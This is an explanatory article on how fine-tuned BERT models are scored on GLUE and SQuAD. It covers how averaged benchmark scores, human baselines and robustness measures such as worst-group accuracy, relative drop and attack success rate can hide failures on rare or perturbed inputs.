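# Clean and robust accuracy in fine-tuned BERT: what average GLUE and SQuAD scores leave out

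## What GLUE and SQuAD scores measure

Clean accuracy and robust accuracy both measure how well a language model does a task. Clean accuracy is its score on new examples collected in the same way as the examples it learned from. Robust accuracy is its score on a second test that is deliberately harder or different, such as one with misspelt words, or one about newspaper articles when the model learned from an encyclopedia. A model can do well on the first test and badly on the second. Much of the evidence about that gap concerns BERT, a model that Google researchers published in 2018, and GLUE and SQuAD, two public collections of language tasks in English.

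### BERT and fine-tuning

BERT is an encoder that takes in a passage of up to 512 tokens (words or fragments of words) and produces a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each vector depends on the words on both sides of its token. BERT does not write replies as a chatbot does. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model: BERT-base, with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and BERT-large, with 340 million.

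Pretraining comes before fine-tuning and needs no human labels. Devlin and colleagues pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They selected 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of those with a blank symbol and 10% with random words, and left the rest unchanged. The model learned to predict the original of each selected token and to judge whether two stretches of text were neighbours in the source document.

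Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on labelled examples of one task, such as film-review sentences marked positive or negative. Every input starts with a classification token, and for a task with K possible answers researchers add a layer W that turns that token's vector C into K probabilities, softmax(CWᵀ). In BERT-base, C has 768 entries, so a task with three possible answers adds 2,304 weights to the existing 110 million. Training then adjusts all the parameters to raise the probability of the correct answer. For GLUE, Devlin and colleagues made three passes over each task's training data and tried four learning rates. They fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, so BERT's GLUE score combines the results of nine models.

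Fine-tuning adjusts the model using only the labelled examples. Any rule that gets them right lowers the training error, including a shortcut, which is a rule that gives right answers for the wrong reason.

To find out whether a model learned something that carries over to new cases, researchers divide their labelled examples into a training set, a development set for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and a test set for the final score. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 536 Wikipedia articles, 80% to training and 10% to each of the other two sets. The test questions therefore concern articles that were not in the training set, but the articles come from the same encyclopedia, and the crowdworkers who wrote the questions followed the same instructions. A score on a standard test set like this one supports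 only an estimate of how the model will do on more examples of the same kind.

A SQuAD score is a good estimate of a model's accuracy on new questions collected the same way. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the SQuAD procedure on new Wikipedia articles and tested more than 100 models from the public leaderboard on the resulting questions. Scores differed from the originals by an average of 1.5 points, although people had been tuning models against SQuAD for years.

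### GLUE's nine tasks and its single score

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combines nine existing English datasets into the General Language Understanding Evaluation. Some tasks present one sentence and others a pair. The table gives the tasks' sizes and metrics, and test scores for BERT-large and human annotators from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Where a task has two metrics, the score is their mean.

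| Task | What the model must decide | Training / test examples | Metric | BERT-large | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 / 1,000 | Matthews correlation | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| SST-2 | Is the film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 / 1,800 | accuracy | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 / 1,700 | accuracy, F1 | 87.35 | 83.55 |
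| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 / 1,400 | Pearson, Spearman correlation | 87.05 | 92.65 |
| QQP | Do two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 / 391,000 | accuracy, F1 | 80.7 | 69.95 |
| MNLI | Does sentence A entail B, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 / 20,000 | accuracy on two test sets | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 / 5,400 | accuracy | 92.7 | 91.2 |
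| RTE | Does text A entail B? | 2,500 / 3,000 | accuracy | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| WNLI | Does A entail B, where B replaces a pronoun in A with a name? | 634 / 146 | accuracy | 65.1 | 95.9 |

Sentiment is the simplest of these tasks. For an invented sentence in the style of SST-2, "The script is thin, but the two leads rescue it", the correct label is positive. In an invented paraphrase pair in the style of QQP, "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming as a grown-up?" count as the same question. Inference is harder to define, as a real item from RTE shows. The text reports that lung cancer has killed Dana Reeve, aged 44, whose late husband was the actor Christopher Reeve, and the second sentence is "Christopher Reeve had an accident". The second sentence is true, but the correct label is "not entailment" because the label depends only on whether the text supports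 the sentence, and nothing in this text does.

According to the GLUE paper's evaluation section, the website takes an unweighted average of the metrics within each task, then the unweighted mean of the nine task scores. BERT-large's column in the table adds up to 724.7, and dividing by nine gives 80.5, which matches its official GLUE score. Under this rule, WNLI, with 146 test items, counts as much as QQP, with 391,000. Many of the same researchers kept the rule for GLUE's harder successor, *SuperGLUE*, saying they lacked a fair criterion for weighting the tasks differently (Wang, Pruksachatkun et al., 2019).

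A few GLUE test sets differ from their training data in genre or label balance. MNLI has a matched test set, with text from the same genres as the training data, and a mismatched one, with text from other genres. BERT-large scored 86.7 on the matched set and 85.9 on the mismatched one. In QQP, the proportion of duplicate questions differs between the training and test data. In WNLI, the training set is balanced, but 65% of the test items have the answer "not entailment". BERT-large scored 65.1 on WNLI, the same score a program would get by always giving that answer.

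### SQuAD, exact match and F1

Each SQuAD item pairs a Wikipedia paragraph with a question whose answer is a span of consecutive words in the paragraph. The dataset has 107,785 question-answer pairs. Fine-tuning BERT on SQuAD adds two vectors, one that scores each token as a possible start of the answer and one that scores it as a possible end. The model returns the span with the highest combined score.

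Rajpurkar and colleagues defined two metrics, which ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Every development and test question has several reference answers, and exact match is the percentage of model answers identical to one of them. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. For example, the SQuAD paper mentions "movement of the monsoon trough" and "monsoon trough" as a typical disagreement between people. If the first is the reference and the second is the model's answer, both words of the answer appear in the reference, which has four words without the article, so F1 is about 0.67.

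- Precision, the share of the answer's words that are in the reference: 2/2 = 1.
- Recall, the share of the reference's words that are in the answer: 2/4 = 0.5.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67.

The model's answer, "monsoon trough", scores 0 on exact match because it matches none of the reference answers exactly. If another annotator had marked "monsoon trough", the model would get full credit on both exact match and F1, because only the best-matching reference counts. An answer from the wrong part of the paragraph that shares no words with any reference scores 0 on both metrics. The final F1 is the mean over all questions.

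*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but that the paragraph does not answer, so a model must also learn when to abstain. A strong system of that time scored 86 F1 on version 1.1 but only 66 on version 2.0.

### BERT's scores and the human baselines

These results are from the original BERT paper, with human scores alongside. SQuAD cells give exact match, then F1, and a dash marks a figure the papers do not report.

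| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, official score | – | 80.5 | 87.1 |
| GLUE, Devlin and colleagues' own average | 79.6 | 82.1 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1, development set | 80.8 / 88.5 | 84.1 / 90.9 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1, test set | – | 85.1 / 91.8 | 82.3 / 91.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0, test set | – | 80.0 / 83.1 | 86.8 / 89.5 |

The two GLUE rows differ because Devlin and colleagues left out WNLI, which they considered problematic, and used one metric per task. Their average matches the per-task scores only if MNLI's two test sets count as separate entries. Fine-tuning first on TriviaQA, another question-answering dataset, raised their SQuAD 1.1 test score.

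A system other than BERT was the first to pass the human score on SQuAD 1.1. By 10 December 2018, the leaderboard included an ensemble (several models combined) that scored 86.0 exact match and 91.7 F1. Passing the human score took longer on SQuAD 2.0, where the top entry on Stanford University's leaderboard in June 2021 scored 90.9 exact match and 93.2 F1, against 86.8 and 89.5 for people. On GLUE, Nangia and Bowman published a human estimate of 87.1 in May 2019, when the best system scored 83.9. By early July, the top score was 88.4.

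The GLUE human baseline of 87.1 is Nangia and Bowman's estimate from crowdworkers. They showed the workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, had five of them label up to 500 test items, and took the majority vote. They call the estimate conservative, and the details support this. On QQP the workers did much worse than BERT-large, which Nangia and Bowman attribute partly to the difficulty of writing instructions that match the dataset's labels. On the items where all five workers agreed, people scored 93.7 and BERT-large 83.5. A model that scores above 87.1 has reproduced the labels of nine datasets better than briefly trained crowdworkers did, which does not show that it understands English better than people do.

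SQuAD's human score has a similar weakness, because it comes from scoring one crowdworker's answer against the others' answers. After practicing on 500 questions with feedback, Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each test set and did significantly better than the original human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues more generally that human baselines on such benchmarks are unreliable.

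### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

All the scores so far measure clean accuracy, which is performance on the unaltered standard test set. Researchers use the word "accuracy" even when the metric is F1 or a correlation. Measuring robust accuracy requires a second test, and three kinds are in use.

Perturbed tests make a small change to standard items, such as a typo, a synonym or an added sentence, that should not change the correct answer. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) give a QNLI example in which the question asks for the population of the Dutch Republic and the sentence breaks off before the number, so the correct label is that the sentence does not contain the answer. A human reader would ignore a random web link at the end of the question, but adding one made all three models they used for checking switch to the wrong label.

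Adversarial tests consist of items that a person or an algorithm chose or wrote because they make a model fail. For ANLI, a dataset that Wang and colleagues include, annotators wrote inference items to fool the current model, researchers trained it further on those items, and the annotators then tried to fool the stronger version. Perturbed and adversarial tests overlap, since an algorithm can try many small changes to an item and keep the one that makes the model fail.

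Differently sourced tests keep the same task but use text from elsewhere that isn't chosen to trip up the model. Besides their new Wikipedia set, Miller and colleagues built SQuAD-style test sets from New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. For the same models, average F1 fell by 3.8 points on the newspaper articles and by 17.4 on the product reviews. A model's robust accuracy therefore depends on the second test, and the figure means little without the name of that test.

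GLUE has included a diagnostic set from the start, with 1,100 handwritten inference examples, each tagged with the linguistic phenomenon it tests. The website shows the results beside the main score but doesn't average them in. One example pairs "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" with "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second entails the first, but not the other way round. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, human experts averaged 0.80 on this set. Models had reached 0.42 by mid-2019, when the top GLUE score was already above the human one.

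### Encoders and GLUE in 2025 and 2026

Large generative models have taken over much of language processing, but fine-tuned encoders remain in wide use because they are small and fast. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an updated encoder called ModernBERT, lists search, classification, detecting toxic prompts and routing queries among their uses, and notes that many of these systems still run on the original BERT. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, November 2026) describes much the same uses.

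Warner and colleagues concede that many people consider GLUE saturated, but they still use it as a common benchmark for smaller encoders. In their comparison, ModernBERT-base scores 88.4 and BERT-base scores 84.7. Shtopko and colleagues report a GLUE score of 86.0 for their 31-million-parameter English model.

These numbers are not comparable to the 80.5 reported in 2018, because they are averages over eight tasks, without WNLI, on the development sets. Shtopko and colleagues try up to 40 combinations of settings per task and report the best, so they choose the settings on the same data they use for the reported scores. For the smaller tasks, both teams also start from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI. The effect can be large. BERT-base scores 66.4 on RTE in the original paper and 78.2 in the newer tables. Neither paper tests its GLUE models on perturbed, adversarial or differently sourced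 versions of the tasks.

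## How an average hides a failure

A GLUE score such as BERT-large's 80.5 can stay almost the same even if the model fails completely on some kinds of sentence, because kinds that are rare in the test data have little effect on the average. The same is true of any average, including those researchers use to report robustness.

Accuracy is the share of test items that a model gets right, so it is also a weighted sum over groups of items. Suppose someone splits a test set into groups that do not overlap, such as sentence pairs with and without a negation word. If group 1 makes up a share p₁ of the items and the model gets a fraction a₁ of them right, and so on for k groups, then

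accuracy = p₁a₁ + p₂a₂ + … + pₖaₖ

When accuracy changes on one group of examples, the task's accuracy changes by that amount times the group's share of the task's examples. GLUE then averages the scores of nine tasks, which divides the effect by nine.

If a model scores 84% on every group in a task, and some change makes it get every item wrong in a group that makes up 1% of the task, task accuracy falls by 0.01 × 84 = 0.84 points. The GLUE score falls by 0.84 / 9, or about 0.09, so BERT-large's score would drop from 80.5 to 80.4. In a task the size of QNLI, the group would contain 54 questions. Each of WNLI's 146 test items contributes about 0.08 points to the GLUE score, so two lucky guesses there would more than cancel the loss.

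By the same formula, a model with 84% accuracy could fail every item in a group as large as 16% of the test set, if it got everything else right.

Some GLUE tasks are scored with F1 or a correlation, which are not sums over groups, so the exact figures differ for those tasks. They still mix groups, though. For example, the CoLA test set has one section from the same sources as the training data and one from other sources, and Wang and colleagues report a single score for both.

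### Worst-group accuracy: BERT on MultiNLI

One remedy is to report worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Researchers can compute it from the existing test set once they decide how to divide that set into groups.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured it for BERT-base on MultiNLI, the dataset behind GLUE's MNLI task. They split the examples into six groups by which of the three labels is correct and whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The table gives the test group sizes from *Mind the GAP* (2024), which uses the same groups.

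| Correct label | Negation word in second sentence | Test items | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | no | 40,496 | 32.7% |
| Neutral | no | 39,930 | 32.3% |
| Contradiction | no | 34,597 | 28.0% |
| Contradiction | yes | 6,655 | 5.4% |
| Neutral | yes | 1,148 | 0.9% |
| Entailment | yes | 886 | 0.7% |

About 77% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, compared with 30% of those without one. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a word like "never". A model that answers "contradiction" for every pair with such a word will be right on most of those pairs. But it will mislabel the invented pair "The committee met on Tuesday" and "The committee never meets on Fridays", whose correct label is neutral.

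With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT averaged 82.5% on the test set and 65.7% on its worst group. Those figures come from 20 passes over the training data. After three passes, in line with Devlin and colleagues' practice, they were 82.8% and 66.0%. On the training data, the 20-pass model got 99.9% right even in its worst group, so it had fitted the rare examples and still did badly on new ones like them. (Sagawa and colleagues' main interest was a training method that targets the worst group, which comes up in the section on training for robustness.)

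*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that the worst group for standard models tends to be neutral pairs with a negation word. If that was the worst group here, raising its accuracy from 65.7% to the average of 82.5% would add 0.16 points to the MultiNLI score and less than 0.02 to the GLUE score. A team that judges its work by GLUE therefore has almost no reason to fix the problem, and would probably not notice the improvement in its score.

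Accuracy on small groups is also hard to measure. Sagawa and colleagues could not get group accuracies from the online leaderboard, which keeps the test labels private, so they pooled the public training and development data, reshuffled them, and put 30% into a new test set. In a run with a wider search over settings, their worst-group accuracy of 66.4% still had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, against 0.1 for the average. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, report a worst-group accuracy of 62.07% for ordinary BERT, with a spread of 4.14 points over three training runs. Their worst group had only 87 items, so one item changes its accuracy by more than a point, and sampling error alone is about five points. The minimum of several noisy figures also tends to be too low, because a group that scores low by chance is more likely to be the minimum.

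Average and worst-group accuracy do not always move together. *Are Compressed Language Models Less Subgroup Robust?* (Gee, Zugarini and Quadrianto, 2024) compares BERT-base with 18 compressed or otherwise modified versions, averaging five runs of each. On MultiNLI, both accuracies mostly fell as the models got smaller. On CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not, most compressed versions lost a little average accuracy but gained worst-group accuracy. The CivilComments groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as "Muslim" or "female". Gee and colleagues suggest that the full-size model overfits this dataset easily. On a third dataset, of US Supreme Court opinions, worst-group accuracy fell to zero for the three distilled models with the fewest layers.

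Someone has to choose the groups, and a failure that the chosen groups don't separate out stays hidden. Ravuru and Srivastava try to automate the choice. A language model reads unlabelled training pairs and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. They keep a pattern only if it correlates with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. If BERT becomes less confident in the label associated with the pattern, they conclude that it was relying on the pattern. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 rewritten inference pairs had kept their correct label.

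On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that survived the statistical filter, and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, relied on six. Neither model relied on the pattern with the highest statistical score, which matched fewer than 1% of the training examples. A correlation in the data is a reason to check a group of examples, but it does not show that a model fails on that group.

### Equal averages, different models

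Two models can also reach the same average by being good at different things. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022, *GLUE-X*) fine-tuned models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on data from other sources for the same tasks. For example, models trained to classify sentiment in film-review sentences from SST-2 were tested on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. The table shows these robust scores for BERT-large and three other models of the period. The mean ranks come from Yang and colleagues' comparison of 19 models, where a lower rank is better. The geometric means are calculated here from the task scores.

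| Task used for fine-tuning | BERT-large | T5-small | ELECTRA-small | GPT2-medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.47 | 89.40 | 89.40 | 91.42 |
| MNLI | 73.33 | 70.67 | 70.57 | 72.82 |
| QNLI | 78.79 | 77.44 | 75.02 | 77.70 |
| RTE | 64.97 | 63.96 | 65.89 | 66.60 |
| MRPC | 62.06 | 71.63 | 59.64 | 57.75 |
| QQP | 69.26 | 67.24 | 65.14 | 67.53 |
| STS-B | 69.76 | 72.58 | 72.36 | 69.16 |
| CoLA | 16.77 | 10.55 | 22.48 | 17.26 |
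| **Mean** | 65.80 | 65.43 | 65.06 | 65.03 |
| Geometric mean | 60.2 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Mean rank | 11.38 | 12.63 | 13.88 | 12.88 |

BERT-large and T5-small are 0.37 points apart on average. BERT-large is ahead on six tasks, but T5-small is almost ten points better at recognising paraphrases after training on MRPC, so someone who needs a paraphrase detector would choose T5-small. ELECTRA-small and GPT2-medium have nearly the same average, 65.06 and 65.03, although GPT2-medium is ahead on five of the eight tasks.

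The weighting of items within a single test set can create a tie in the same way. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026) makes this point about easy and hard questions. Suppose two models both get 95% of easy items right, while one gets 60% of hard items and the other 40%. If 90% of the test is easy, they score 91.5 and 89.5. If half of it is easy, the same models score 77.5 and 67.5.

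Robust accuracy is usually an average as well. BERT-large scores 33.68 on Adversarial GLUE, the perturbed copy of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues found that it scored 45.86 on items where an algorithm swapped words using a knowledge base, and 10.53 on items adapted from an adversarial version of SQuAD. That last category has only 57 items, of which BERT-large got six right. RoBERTa-large and a version of it trained on perturbed inputs had nearly equal averages, 50.21 and 50.47, but the specially trained version scored 29 points higher on one family of template-written tests and more than seven points lower on word swaps that fit the context.

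Averaging over test sets can also hide a failure. *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018) reports that BERT-base fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 84.0 on its development set. The model scored 80.4 on SNLI, another crowdsourced inference dataset, and 55.0 on SICK, whose sentences derive from image and video captions. The mean of the SNLI and SICK scores is 67.7, which is 12.7 points from each.

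Researchers also often average scores over random seeds, the starting numbers that determine, among other things, the order of the training examples. If half the runs of a fine-tuning recipe score 70 on some test and half score 50, the mean is 60, but a company that deploys the model uses a single run, which scores either 70 or 50.

### Other ways to combine scores

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that the plain mean remains the default for GLUE and many later benchmarks. Critics object that outliers can sway the mean and that a point on one task may not be comparable to a point on another. The paper adds a problem of incentives, because a team that trails the leader on the mean of m tasks can catch up by gaining m times the gap on whichever tasks are easiest to improve. On GLUE, a team half a point behind can catch up by gaining 4.5 points on a single task. BERT-base's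 RTE score is 11.8 points higher in recent papers than in the original, which adds 1.3 points to a nine-task average.

Ranking models by their lowest score would force developers to work on their worst result. This makes sense for groups within one task, where every score is on the same scale, but it works badly across GLUE's tasks. CoLA is scored with a correlation, which tends to be lower than accuracy, and it was the lowest score for all 19 models in Yang and colleagues' table and for their human annotators. So in practice, ranking models by their lowest GLUE score would rank them by CoLA alone.

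*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recommends the geometric or harmonic mean because GLUE mixes different metrics. Both give more weight to low scores, so raising a low score helps a model more than raising a high one by the same number of points. In the table above, the geometric mean widens BERT-large's lead over T5-small from 0.4 points to 3, again because of CoLA.

The mean rank is the average of a model's ranks on each task, which removes the problem of different scales. It also removes the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.1 points on a task counts as much as a lead of 10 if no other model scores in between. A model's mean rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison. By mean rank, GPT2-medium is a full place ahead of ELECTRA-small, and ELECTRA-small is level with BERT-base, although BERT-base's mean score is almost a point lower.

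**Pairwise comparison.** Voting theory offers rules that count how often one system beats another. Copeland's rule, for example, scores a system by the number of rivals it beats on most tasks minus the number that beat it. *What are the best systems?* (2022) proposes the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking that disagrees least, over all pairs of systems, with the rankings on the individual tasks. A system can rank high under these rules by being slightly better on many tasks, and a severe failure on one task counts no more than a narrow loss. The results can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

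Which of the two tied models in the table wins depends on the rule. ELECTRA-small wins on the minimum and the geometric mean, while GPT2-medium wins on mean rank and pairwise comparison. The choice of rule matters less at the top of the GLUE leaderboard, where *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) re-ranked 30 systems with seven alternative rules. All seven ranked the same system first as the mean did, but four of them included only two of the mean's top three systems in their own top three.

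None of these rules helps with the 1% group from the beginning of this section, because they all start from task scores. If a task score has fallen by only 0.84 points, a ranking based on it will change little or not at all. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) measures how evenly a model's performance is spread over the subdomains of a benchmark. An uneven spread suggests that a few subdomains may dominate the overall score. This is a useful check on the benchmark, but someone still has to define the subdomains.

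### The case for one trusted number

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) defend the standard test set and the single score, though they agree that existing benchmarks, including GLUE, are broken. They argue that when one system clearly beats another on a benchmark, that should be strong evidence that it is better at the task. For this to hold, the test items must cover the full range of language in the domain and be free enough of shortcuts that a system cannot come close to human scores without the skills in question. A clear gain on such a benchmark should then carry over to any other valid test of the same task in the same domain.

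They oppose replacing standard tests with collections of items that current models get wrong. Such a collection can leave out skills that the reference model already has, so a new model could lose those skills without penalty. It also lets a team rise on the leaderboard by building a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. A low score on it proves little, since any imperfect model would fail a test made up of its own errors. They also worry that without a trusted metric, specialists can pick the evaluation that makes their work look good and newcomers have no clear target.

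Bowman and Dahl's requirement of full coverage does not by itself keep an average from hiding a failure. A test set could contain every construction in its natural proportion, and a total failure on 1% of the items would still lower the average by at most one point. A larger test set helps, but only if someone reports accuracy for each group. They estimate that a few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, and that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They put the cost of 500,000 inference items with ten labels each at over $1 million. In a test set of that size, a 1% group would have 5,000 items, enough to measure its accuracy to within about 1.3 points.

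Later benchmark designers accepted parts of the argument. In Adversarial GLUE, Wang and colleagues cite Bowman and Dahl on the need for accurate labels, and they discarded around 90% of the automatically altered items after checks by software and by people. But they kept only alterations that fooled all three of their reference models, a kind of selection that Bowman and Dahl criticise. Yang and colleagues avoided this selection in GLUE-X by using whole datasets from other sources. They still found that scores fell by about 20% on average, so the drop does not depend on picking items that models fail.

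Bowman and Dahl do want extra scores for one purpose, detecting social bias, and they propose separate test sets that researchers would report next to the main result. SuperGLUE had already required its users to run a gender bias test before they could see their other test results, but a large majority of the papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left the bias result out. Among other fixes, Bowman and Dahl suggest a leaderboard that would return only a combined score. This would stop authors from omitting the bias score, but it would also prevent readers from seeing it separately.

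## Ways to report clean and robust accuracy side by side

Common ways of comparing clean and robust accuracy can rank the same models in opposite orders, so printing the two scores in neighbouring columns can leave readers unsure which model handles altered inputs better. Suppose model A scores 93 on a standard test set and 42 on a perturbed version of it, while model B scores 86 and 40. In the table, C stands for clean accuracy and R for robust accuracy.

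| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | C | 93 | 86 | A |
| Robust accuracy | R | 42 | 40 | A |
| Drop in points | C − R | 51 | 46 | B |
| Relative drop | (C − R) / C | 54.8% | 53.5% | B |

Model A is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy also drops more from the clean test to the robust one, both in percentage points and as a share of its clean accuracy.

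### Robust accuracy, drop and relative drop

Someone choosing between the two models needs only C and R. Accuracy in use is again a weighted sum, (1 − q) × C + q × R, where q is the share of inputs that resemble the perturbed test. Model A is more accurate for every value of q, by seven points if no inputs are perturbed and by two if all of them are. The two-point lead may be due to chance, though, because with 1,000 test items each robust score has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

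The drop in points measures how much accuracy a given model loses under the perturbation. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, calculates it item by item on three GLUE tasks and on AdvGLUE++, a collection of attacked versions of GLUE items. An item scores 1 if the model is right on the original and wrong on the altered version, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The drop is the mean of these scores, so gains cancel losses.

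A small drop in accuracy is not always a good sign, because a model that guesses on a balanced two-way task scores about 50 on both tests and has no drop. Two models can also have the same drop but different scores. Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, fine-tuned an encoder to label medical articles by type, such as "randomized controlled trial". The basic version had an F1 of 0.668 on clean text and 0.573 on perturbed text. A version trained to ignore the articles' medical topics had 0.671 and 0.576. Both dropped by 0.095, although the second was slightly better on each test.

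*Beyond Clean Text* (2026) uses the drop to compare encoders with generative models at detecting events in Bangla text. The encoders had higher F1 on clean text but lost more when the text contained spelling errors or speech-recognition mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B, a generative model, scored 57.6 on clean text and lost 2.7 points on average, leaving an average of 54.9 on noisy text. The generative models are more robust by this measure, but a reader choosing a model for noisy text needs to compare the models' scores on that text rather than their drops.

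The relative drop is the drop divided by the clean score. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it as the Performance Drop Rate, for attacks on the instructions given to generative models, because a fall in points means little when tasks use different metrics and models start from different scores. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) instead reports the share of the score that remains. Its "GLUE robustness ratio" is the score on altered versions of GLUE items divided by the score on the originals. Model A's ratio is 0.452 and model B's is 0.465, so a small model can have a higher ratio than a large one that is more accurate.

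The relative drop can be misleading when researchers calculate it for each item and then average. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a score that rises from 0.1 to 0.8 under perturbation, a drop of −700%, while a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%. The two changes are equal and opposite, but their mean relative drop is about −306%, which suggests a large improvement. If the original score is zero and the perturbed one is not, the relative drop is undefined. Calculating it once from the two total scores avoids most of these problems.

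### Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

An attack algorithm searches for changes to the test items that make a particular model answer wrongly, so each model is tested on different perturbed items. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test items that the model still answers correctly after the attack. The algorithm normally skips items the model already got wrong, and these count as wrong.

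Attack success rate has a different denominator:

attack success rate = items turned from right to wrong / items originally right

Suppose that model A's 42 is an accuracy under attack on 1,000 items. It had 930 right to begin with and 420 afterwards, so the attack turned 510, and 510 / 930 = 54.8%. This is the relative drop from the table. The two are always equal when the attack touches only originally correct items, because then every item in R was also in C:

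attack success rate = (C − R) / C

In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that their fine-tuned BERT-base scored 92.09% on clean SST-2 and 6.32% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with similar ones. They also report an attack success rate of 93.14%, which is one minus 6.32 / 92.09, and an average performance drop rate of 81.73%, which is the mean of the success rates of three attacks. Readers can calculate both rates from the clean accuracy and the accuracy under each attack.

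Some papers divide by all the test items instead. In *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) attacked BERT-base on 100 items from SST-2. The model classified 48 correctly before the attack, and TextFooler made it get 45 of those wrong. The formula in their problem statement divides by the whole dataset, which gives 45%, but their results table divides by the attacked items, which gives 93.75%. Dividing by the whole dataset gives the drop in accuracy in points, here 48 − 3 = 45. For model A the two versions would be 51% and 54.8%. The clean score of 48 is also a problem, because random guessing would get about 50 on a two-way task.

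The conflict between models A and B also appears in real results. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned models to detect gender-biased text, either directly or after training on a related dataset. The extra training raised BERT-large's clean accuracy from 74.3 to 78.7 and left its accuracy under attack at 38.3. Its attack success rate rose from 48.5% to 51.3% because it had more correct answers to lose. By that measure the model looks less robust, even though it became better on ordinary text and no worse under attack.

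Both measures also assume label validity, meaning the changed item still has its original correct answer. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack as successful only if the label is still valid and a detector does not flag the item.

### The same items, before and after

When every model is tested on the same fixed set of perturbed items, the relative drop in accuracy can differ from the share of right answers turned wrong, because a model may miss an original item but get its perturbed version right. Each item falls into one of four cells, according to whether the model gets the original right and whether it gets the perturbed version right.

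| | Right on perturbed version | Wrong on perturbed version |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on original** | kept | lost |
| **Wrong on original** | gained | wrong twice |

Clean accuracy (C) is kept + lost, and robust accuracy is kept + gained. Here kept is the share of examples the model gets right on both the clean and perturbed inputs, lost is the share it gets right only on the clean input, and gained is the share it gets right only on the perturbed input. The share of correct clean answers that become wrong is lost / C. The relative drop in accuracy is (lost − gained) / C, which is smaller whenever gained is above zero.

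Ming and colleagues' hardest perturbation replaced every medical term with another of the same kind and also deleted, inserted or swapped words. Under it, their basic classifier lost 25.41% of the labels it had found correctly on the clean text. Its recall, the share of all true labels that it found, fell from 0.658 to 0.513, a relative drop of 22.0%. Recall fell by less because the classifier also found some labels on the perturbed text that it had missed on the clean text, about two in every hundred true labels.

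Without item-by-item results, a reader can still put limits on the "kept" cell:

max(0, C + R − 100) ≤ kept ≤ min(C, R)

Model A answers between 35% (93 + 42 − 100) and 42% of the items correctly in both versions, and model B between 26% and 40%. The perturbation therefore turned between 54.8% and 62.4% of model A's right answers wrong, and between 53.5% and 69.8% of model B's. Model B's range contains model A's, so we cannot tell from the two scores which model changes its right answers more often.

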